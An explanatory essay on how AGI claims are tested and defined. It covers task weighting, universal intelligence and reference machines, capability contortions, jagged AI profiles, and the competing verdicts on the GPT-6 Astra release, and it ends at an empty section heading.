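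Da Pelo and colleagues also gave other language models information about the two-step task without training them on human choices. The best of these models averaged 0.54 on the prediction measure, on which Centaur had scored 0.51 in the magic-carpet version of the task. The researchers take this as a sign that a close behavioral fit is fairly easy to get. They warn that the figures are not strictly comparable, because they estimated each probability by asking a model the same question 150 times.

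A larger problem with this comparison is that the researchers gave the models files listing where each ship would go and which aliens would give treasure on each turn, which players find out only after choosing. When the researchers withheld the current turn's rewards, the averages for two models rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing between two options. The experiment shows that a system can come close to human choices in a very unhuman way, but not that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does from the same information.

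Good predictions are a reason to use Centaur as a predictor, but the claim that it thinks as people do needs separate evidence about its internal process. If an AGI only has to match people's results, though, a low LAPITHS score doesn't count against calling a system an AGI. One of Centaur's four marks depends on having a small working memory, and few people would call a system less intelligent because it could remember more.

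### Capability contortions

A system can also produce the same result as a human by using a different function from the one the tester meant to test. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion, where a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. In their main example, a developer puts a whole codebase into a model's context window because the model can't learn it and remember it later. This uses working memory in place of long-term storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

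Another example is a model that looks up facts in a database or on the internet because it can't reliably recall them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides the model's trouble retrieving what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. These are predictions about results, so testers can check them by giving a system more material and waiting longer. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters in response to experience. If memory doesn't have to be part of the original model, it is hard to see why a module that stores text should fail automatically if it does the same job.

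### When a notebook counts as memory

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, consults it without hesitation and trusts what he finds there.

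An AI system that writes and rereads its own notes could meet the same conditions. Its notes would also differ from an internet search, which Burnell and colleagues don't count as memory. A search can't find what a user told the system in an earlier conversation unless someone kept a record. A system that decides what to record and later finds it at the right moment does much of what remembering involves.

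The notes might still replace only part of human memory. They would probably be enough for an invented cipher, because anyone who can read the rules can apply them. They would help the system sign off emails the way a user prefers only if it checked them without a reminder. A person who has lost the ability to ride a bicycle can't recover it by reading a description. A substitute should therefore get credit only for the tasks on which it works, at the delays and amounts of material that people can manage, not for "memory" as a whole after one successful test.

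Testers can publish results both with and without the notes instead of choosing one as the true measure, much as GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Competence and performance

A system can fail a test of a function it has, just as it can pass one without having the function. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) applies this distinction to AI and calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which superficial limits on the human or the machine aren't mistaken for a missing ability.

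Cameron Buckner argues that researchers often judge machines against an inflated picture of human thinking. For example, someone might dismiss a model because it relies on associations, without checking how often people do the same. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, which means unfairly treating the human way as the standard. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something else about the test caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a successful method because it isn't the human one.

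The transparent popcorn bag may be an example of the first bias. If a model keeps track of beliefs but doesn't realize that people recognize what they see through clear plastic, its wrong answer is poor evidence about belief tracking. If a model uses some of the same attention heads for false-belief tasks and for Python, concluding from this alone that it doesn't understand false beliefs would be an example of the second bias.

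Someone determined to defend a model could explain away any failure like this, so they should say in advance which change to the test would remove the problem. If the model still fails when the story states that the character recognizes the popcorn, the explanation was wrong. Testers should be equally suspicious of success, because an ability that appears only under one carefully chosen prompt is of little use to anyone who doesn't know the prompt.

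A method that differs from the human one isn't necessarily worse, but it may fail on different problems. Suppose one program stores the answers to all 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, while another adds the digits and carries. Both get full marks on a test of two-digit addition, but only the second can add 123 and 456. A tester who had looked at how the programs worked would have known this without trying it.

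## The argument that the choice of tasks decides the result

A tester can often make a machine look better or worse than people by choosing which tasks to include. Some critics conclude that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. Simple arithmetic shows when the choice of tasks can change the result in this way.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a person scores 0.9 on a test of reading people's moods and 0.4 on a test of arithmetic, while a machine scores 0.5 and 0.7. To combine the scores, the tester gives the mood test a weight of w and the arithmetic test the remaining weight, 1 − w. The totals are

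person: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

machine: 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

The person leads only if the weight of the mood test is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, the person leads by 0.65 to 0.60. If the tester lowers that weight to 40%, the machine leads by 0.62 to 0.60.

The same can happen with any number of tests. If each system leads on at least one test, the tester can rank either system first by giving nearly all the weight to a test on which that system leads. This is impossible only if the systems tie on every test or one dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

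A tester can also change the weights without meaning to. Suppose the tester takes a plain average but adds a second arithmetic test, on which both get the same scores as on the first. The machine now leads by 0.63 to 0.57, because the mood test's share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. The surplus of law questions in MMLU is a hidden weighting of this kind. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly note that the result of a human intelligence test depends on the types of problem and their weights, which reflect the designers' culture, values and theory of intelligence.

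The abilities of current AI are uneven enough that such reversals could easily occur. AI agents have proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, but Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They also report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. A tester who measured learning per word might therefore rank a child above a model that knows far more.

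### Rankings that no weighting can reverse

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in the AGI score and tied on the other three, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-4 could at most tie, if the score counted only memory storage, memory retrieval and speed.

Weights still affect how close GPT-5 comes to 100%. It would score 100% if only mathematics counted and zero if only memory storage did.

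Dominance also depends on how finely the tester divides the tasks. Each of the ten ability scores is a total of scores on narrower abilities, so GPT-4 could have done better on a narrow task without this showing in the ability score. Dominance becomes rarer as the tester compares more scores. If two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each of ten independent tasks, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 1 in 512. With 20 tasks, it is about 1 in 524,000.

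If a definition of AGI requires a system to do at least as well as the human reference on every function, the weights given to those functions can't affect whether it passes. Adding a function to the list, however, may turn a pass into a fail. Critics who object to arbitrary weights therefore have a good argument against totals and rankings, but they need a separate argument about which functions are on the list.

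### Counting every possible task equally

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average across all possible problems. This result, known as the No Free Lunch theorem, shows why counting every possible task equally is not a useful way to avoid choosing tasks.

A similar result for prediction is easier to see. Suppose a system sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Each opening pair begins two of the eight possible sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Whatever the system predicts after 00, it will be right for either 000 or 001 and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three pairs, so every system gets exactly four of the eight sequences right, whether it looks for patterns, always predicts 1 or predicts that every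 pattern it finds will break.

The tie comes from treating all eight sequences as equally likely. If real sequences tended to continue their patterns, the system that looked for patterns would do best. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes François Chollet making this objection. He argued that the laws of physics make our universe a specialized environment, so the tasks that matter in it are not a uniform sample of all possible problems.

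Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that an AI able to do anything computable isn't feasible. They reason that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. The point about resources is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns equally weighted averages. One learning method can also serve many tasks that share a structure, as they acknowledge.

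Contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion, an AI could not escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, because a rule for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, and the theorem covers it too.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter count every task that a computer can describe, but they give simple ones more weight. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with the formula

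Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
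- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The set of environments, E, is infinite, so they can't all have equal weight. Under the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

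Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In their example, a test taker must give the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Test designers mark 10 as correct because they expect an intelligent person to prefer the simpler rule.

On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It excels in one environment, which has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and fails in the rest. A basic program that usually repeats the actions that have earned it rewards would rank above Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would do especially well either, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses.

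Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if one could, the score would still depend on the choice of reference machine.

#### Why the reference machine matters

The choice of reference machine can greatly change an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. Any general-purpose computer can imitate another by running an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to the shortest program. For many purposes this difference is negligible, since an extra 100 bits hardly matter in a program of a billion bits. But in the formula, 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This matters most for simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments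 are more complex.

This can change the ranking of the person and the machine in the earlier example. Suppose that their scores are rewards in two environments, and ignore all other environments. If the mood environment takes 2 bits to describe and the arithmetic environment takes 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. The mood environment then has 8/9 of the combined weight, more than the 3/7 that the person needs to lead. On a reference machine that swaps the two description lengths, the mood environment has 1/9 of the weight, and the person falls behind.

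Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the weights given to different environments can almost entirely decide an agent's score. They describe an environment in which one opening action brings full reward forever and another brings none, and they give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it opens with the good action and below 0.001 if it opens with the bad one, whatever it can do in all the other environments.

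For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is some reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on a different one.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where they differ, then rewards the first forever and gives the second nothing, while another environment does the opposite. Even GPT-5 would no longer dominate GPT-4 if the tester counted every environment, because some environments reward only GPT-4's mistakes.

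Leike and Hutter recommend treating the machines behind these contrived examples as unnatural, but they know of no rule that identifies a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find such a rule by studying how easily different machines can simulate each other, but the long-run average he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that a standard machine can run with a short interpreter, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

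The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, accepts that the choice may matter in practice. It suggests training a system on as much data as possible from "interesting sources", but someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

An agent that performs well on average across all possible worlds may also be of little use in this one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that AIXI would be a dangerous driver because it would start with no knowledge of Earth, while Google's self-driving system has knowledge of roads but would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

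### Can a small change reverse the verdict?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined unless it specifies the family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how to score performance, and the available resources. Majumdar calls "human-level" a "sociological comparison" and considers it unsuitable for a theoretical definition because people differ in abilities, education and tools.

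It is reasonable to ask for these details, but a sociological comparison of a machine with the median person can still be exact once the tester has specified the people and the tasks. Statisticians can likewise calculate a country's median income once they have settled whom to include and what counts as income.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks and each score lies between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most 0.01, so the verdict can change only if the average was already within 0.01 of the pass mark.

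A system that passes a test by a wide margin would probably still pass if the weights changed, but it might fail every task if the tester reworded them slightly. Language models have failed in roughly this way on altered theory-of-mind stories.

Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Similar limits apply to almost any question about what programs will do, including whether they will ever stop running. Testers can still gather strong evidence about a particular system.

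### Are people general?

A list of human cognitive functions includes only things that people can do. Yampolskiy argues that this makes it a poor test of general intelligence, because there are many things that no person could learn.

One of Yampolskiy's examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibers connect each eye to the brain. LeCun argues that if these fibers were cut and reconnected in a random order, even in infancy, the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. A program that ignored which inputs were neighbors would learn equally well whether or not the image was scrambled.

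LeCun's example is a thought experiment, but there is also experimental evidence. Psychologists have found that people perform much worse when asked to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. At the longest-route task, they do worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, draw on Moravec's paradox. Walking is easy for people but hard for computers, while chess is hard for people but much easier for computers. They attribute this to evolution, since survival depended on walking, not chess.

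The paradox is also a problem for anyone who wants to weight tasks by difficulty. If testers ask the general public which tasks are hard, chess will get a lot of weight and walking almost none, but the weights may be reversed if they ask robot engineers.

In 1998 Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and memorization were in the lowlands, proving theorems and playing chess were in the foothills, and physical movement and social interaction were among the peaks. This order has held up only in part. AI can now prove very hard theorems and still struggles with housework, but language models can converse fluently, which Moravec might have expected to come much later.

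#### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in 2025, and Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis, with Elon Musk's support, accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment.

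Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, since real brains can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Storing an arbitrary rule of this kind would take about 10³⁰ bits, which is more than any brain could store.

No computer could store it either, so this argument shows that every real system is specialized, not that people are more specialized than machines. Hassabis and Musk's appeal to unlimited time and memory has a similar weakness, because a 1980s home computer could also run any program given both. Examples such as chess and the longest route are better evidence, since they are ordinary problems on which people do worse than fairly simple programs.

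A list of human abilities would be a biased test for the most general possible mind. It would leave out echolocation and the ability to guess a person's face from their voice. Yampolskiy reports that AI can do the second to some extent. But there is good reason to leave out both if the question is whether a machine can do what the human mind does. Yampolskiy would call a machine that passed a test of human abilities "human-level AI" and keep "AGI" for an agent that can learn anything any other agent can.

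#### An alternative based on adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the system learns.

Measuring how fast systems learn still leaves the problem of choosing tasks. If one system learns chess in an hour and cooking in a month, and another does the reverse, a tester can rank them only by weighting the two tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues count only useful tasks in order to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones, but they leave it to others to define "useful".

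### The values behind the list

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI expresses a view of what is worth doing. The paper calls intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another thick concept, because when we call someone healthy we both describe their body and approve of its condition.

They find such judgments in several definitions. OpenAI's economic definition prioritizes paid work. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework leaves out physical tasks without giving a reason, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

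Also in 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that large language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that these models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never explained why those abilities mattered less than translation or programming, which the models did well.

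Other choices are harder to notice because most definitions share them. Testers usually assess one system working alone, although people solve many problems in groups. Many definitions also treat intelligence as skill at achieving a given goal and leave out the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Under such a definition, an AI would get no credit for recognizing a bad instruction and objecting to it.

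Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state these judgments openly and to give the people AI will affect a say. They don't regard the judgments as flaws. Their argument shows that testers have to defend their lists, but it doesn't make the test results a matter of opinion. Two doctors may disagree about whether a treatment's main purpose is to relieve pain or prolong life and still agree on how much pain it relieves.

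Wider participation would make the choice of tasks fairer, but it might not produce a complete list of functions. For example, the employees in Prunty and colleagues' survey mostly overlooked object permanence, which was the AI systems' weakest capability.

A list of tasks can also influence what developers build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on university rankings and grain grades, which found that organizations come to treat a standard as natural once they have arranged their work around it. If AI companies competed for a high AGI score, they might neglect abilities that earn no points, such as motor skill. People might then come to see those abilities as having little to do with intelligence, which would make the original choice of tasks seem more justified than it was.

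### Is the jagged profile an illusion?

AI systems perform far above human level on some functions and far below it on others. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether this unevenness is a fundamental property of AI or an artifact of comparing AI with people.

A machine's apparent unevenness could be an artifact of people's own uneven abilities. Suppose a single scale of difficulty from 0 to 10 applies to every task, and a machine can handle level 5 on all of them. If people can handle level 1 in mental multiplication, level 5 in understanding stories and level 9 in walking, the machine will look far better than people at multiplication, equal to them at understanding stories and far worse at walking, only because people's levels differ between tasks.

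To test whether this happens with real systems, researchers would need a common scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on people. The complexity measure in Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't provide one, because it depends on the reference machine and measures an environment's complexity rather than how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complex environment can still give the full reward for every action.

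Some kinds of unevenness don't depend on a human baseline. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. Small changes in wording, formatting or length can cause the error. A model that answers a question correctly in one wording but not in an equivalent one is inconsistent with itself, even if people judge which prompts look similar.

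Researchers can also compare models with each other. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) introduces SciAidanBench, a test of generating scientific ideas, to study how models' performance varies between general and scientific creativity and across scientific fields. If one model is ahead in biology and another in physics, their strengths differ regardless of how well people do. The paper describes the systematic study of jaggedness as at an early stage.

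*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to missing abilities, including metacognition. People who notice their own mistakes can recover from them, so they may finish a long task even if they are worse than a machine at each step. Suppose a machine gets each step right 99% of the time and a single uncorrected error ruins the work. It would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time if it corrected no errors, and 95% of the time if it noticed and corrected nine out of ten.

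The paper assumes this explanation without proving it, but researchers could test it. If a lack of metacognition causes much of the unevenness, training a model to catch its own errors should improve its results on many long tasks at once and make little difference on short ones. If the unevenness appears only because models are measured against humans, the training would not have this effect.

The overall shape of GPT-5's profile may depend a lot on the human scale, but this matters less if AGI is defined as matching people. GPT-5 retained nothing from one session to the next, which is a real difference from people.

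### Choosing tasks for a reason

A choice of tasks is arbitrary if a different choice would have been equally reasonable and would have changed the verdict. Most tests of AGI include some choices that are well justified and some that aren't. There is a strong case for testing long-term memory in a comparison with the human mind, since an adult who remembered nothing from one day to the next would need constant help. But there is no comparable case for giving memory storage exactly 10% of the total score instead of 8% or 15%.

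#### Stating a purpose

People can justify their choice of tasks by what they need a system to do, but not by the word "intelligence" alone. A family buying a household robot can reasonably ignore its knowledge of calculus, and a mathematician choosing a research assistant can reasonably ignore its ability to fold laundry. They can rank the same two systems in opposite orders without contradicting each other.

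The drawback is that each verdict applies only to its own purpose. A tester could also choose a purpose to fit the results, so the purpose needs to be public before testing begins. A broad purpose may settle very little. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", which would rule out most random programs but leave almost every existing dispute unresolved.

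#### Sampling by a published rule

Another safeguard is to draw tasks at random from a defined collection, so that nobody can pick those that favor a particular system. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) proposes estimating universal intelligence by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical version of the measure. A newer test, SuperARC, generates tasks at chosen levels of complexity.

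Random sampling makes the remaining uncertainty measurable. If a system can do 80% of the tasks in a large collection, a random sample of 100 will usually give a result between 72% and 88%. Sampling also prevents favoritism in picking tasks from the collection, but the choice of collection still has to be justified. Random computer programs, the duties in a list of occupations and the experiments in psychology journals would all give different samples, and only the last would come close to covering human cognitive functions.

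#### Varying the choices

Testers can also change the tasks and weights to see whether the verdict changes. They have to limit the variation, because if every weighting is allowed, a verdict holds only when the winner scores at least as well as the other on every task. In the example of the person and the machine, the person leads at every weight from 45% to 55% but not at every weight from 40% to 60%. A tester who considers the wider range reasonable should report that there is no clear winner.

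The same check works on the AGI score. Suppose each ability can have any weight from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%. A model's total is lowest when its five weakest abilities get 15% each and its five strongest get 5% each, and highest when these weights are swapped.

| Model | Lowest total | Equal weights | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.5% | 27% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.5% | 57% | 70.5% |

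GPT-5's lowest total is above GPT-4's highest, so GPT-5 stays ahead even if each model gets a different set of weights. But the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI fails under some weights in this range.

The verdict that GPT-5 was not an AGI holds under any weighting that gives every ability some weight. To give GPT-5 full marks, a tester would have to remove eight of the ten abilities, leaving only mathematics and reading and writing, which count as one ability.

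## One system judged by competing standards: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within days, the company's president and the head of its main chip supplier both suggested that AGI had arrived, and several researchers disagreed. They could all see the same test results but applied different standards.

### The announcements

At a press briefing for the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before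 the launch, he was less specific, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), however, Brockman relied on OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". That description doesn't specify any tasks or which people the systems should be compared with.

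Huang had accepted a more specific standard in March. The podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) quotes him as answering, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Huang added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. If AI had already met this standard in March, Astra can't have been the first to meet it in September, so Huang was either using a different standard by then or repeating his earlier claim.

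Nvidia also had a financial interest in the claim. It had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips. That interest is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The companies later replaced the AGI clause with a fixed term, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). By September, Brockman could talk about an "AGI era" without contractual consequences.

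### Which tests Astra has taken

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The oldest is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, or Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests. Scientific American reports that GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. Astra would probably pass too, but that is an inference from a different model.

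Testers have assessed Astra on reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The table groups the main tests by the functions they cover.

| Function | Proposed tests | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Imitation Game | Earlier GPT models only |
| Creativity | Lovelace Test | Earlier GPT models only |
| Mathematics and expert knowledge | FrontierMath Tier 4; Humanity's Last Exam | 97.6%; 57.2% with tools |
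| Learning and reasoning in unfamiliar settings | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Planning and carrying out work on a computer | OSWorld 2.0; Agents' Last Exam; Terminal-Bench 4.0; AutomationBench | 72.6%; 59.3%; 57.9%; 41.4% |
| Perception and movement in the physical world | Coffee test; robot control; driving | Outside the areas tested |
| Learning over a long course of study | Robot Student Test | Outside the areas tested |

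Most of these tests have no pass mark for AGI, so few of the scores amount to a pass or a fail. The clearest successes are FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as saturated, meaning that the model's score is too close to the maximum for the test to measure much further progress. Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench, but without a human baseline this doesn't show that it did worse than people. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam isn't obviously a failure either, since the questions come from specialists in many fields and few people could answer that many alone.

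The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the games on which Astra did well, said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that the games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence.

For a DeepMind cognitive profile of Astra, these results provide good evidence about reasoning and problem solving, some about planning, and little about social cognition, metacognition or memory over several days. Most of the tests also require several functions at once, so if Astra fails an office task, the score doesn't show whether it misread the screen, made a bad plan or lost track of the instructions.

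Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar environments, but discarded it afterward and couldn't build on it in later tasks. This is a clue about its memory, but a test of memory storage would have to check whether Astra could build on its notes if its harness let it keep them.

The commentary also shows that Astra could work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80%. An employer might reject a worker who failed half the time, but people also fail at long tasks, so a fair comparison would need people's success rates on the same work.

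### The Marcus–Brundage test

When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, replied to Huang, he referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set the tasks at three levels:

- Ordinary adults: follow the plot, characters and jokes of a new film; understand a new novel equally well; write engaging, accurate biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
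- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- The most capable people: write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel he and Marcus both accept. Brundage must give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus must give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

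Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that does eight must do at least two that challenge the most capable people. Most well-educated adults would manage about four. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but some of the tasks, such as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, are beyond an ordinary graduate.

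A system that passes eight tasks is very probably general, but one that fails most of them might still match an ordinary adult. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester also accuses Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, of shifting the debate from that definition to the harder list. Both standards were public long before Astra, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to the results. But a critic with two published standards can still choose the one a system is less likely to meet.

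The list also covers human functions unevenly. Six of the ten tasks consist of writing text, code or formal proofs. The film and novel tasks test social cognition, because the system has to understand the characters' motives, and the video game task tests learning. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. No task requires a system to remember something for several days, so a system could pass all ten and still have the gap in memory storage that GPT-5 had.

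0dev's news digest *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria. Astra's published results are directly relevant to only a few of them. Its success at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it might pass the video-game task, although commercial games are much larger and more varied. The coding benchmarks are less informative because none of the scores shows that Astra can write 10,000 lines without a bug.

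### Why the tests must apply to one system

Marcus and Brundage do not allow "10 completely separate systems" to perform the ten tasks. They allow some tailoring to each task, since people also study films before writing a screenplay, but not a system built for one purpose. Without this condition, ten narrow programs that can each do only one task could pass the test together.

The wording might still allow two or three systems to share the tasks, and the judges can decide how general the successful systems are. That flexibility suits a bet about what AI can do by a certain date, but a claim that Astra is an AGI needs a stricter rule. If one system did five of the tasks and another did the remaining five, AI as a whole would have done all ten, but neither system would reach eight.

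An internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, found the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Astra then translated it into formal language and verified it, according to AGI Society. The discovery therefore belongs in the internal model's profile and could count toward the Nobel-quality task. Astra's part is closer to the proof-formalization task, which requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics under the clarified rules. Axios reports that Astra itself also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

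If OpenAI combined the two models in one product, testers could reasonably treat that product as a single system, as Burnell and colleagues do with built-in tools. But they would then be testing the product rather than Astra.

Combining the worst failures of several models would produce a profile as misleading as one that combined their best achievements. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI was nowhere near the standard of a well-educated adult, and described spending three hours supervising a model while it moved some playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that model was GPT-5.6, not Astra. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop must have opened well before Astra's release, so most of its losses are weak evidence about Astra.

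### Verdicts that depend on the standard

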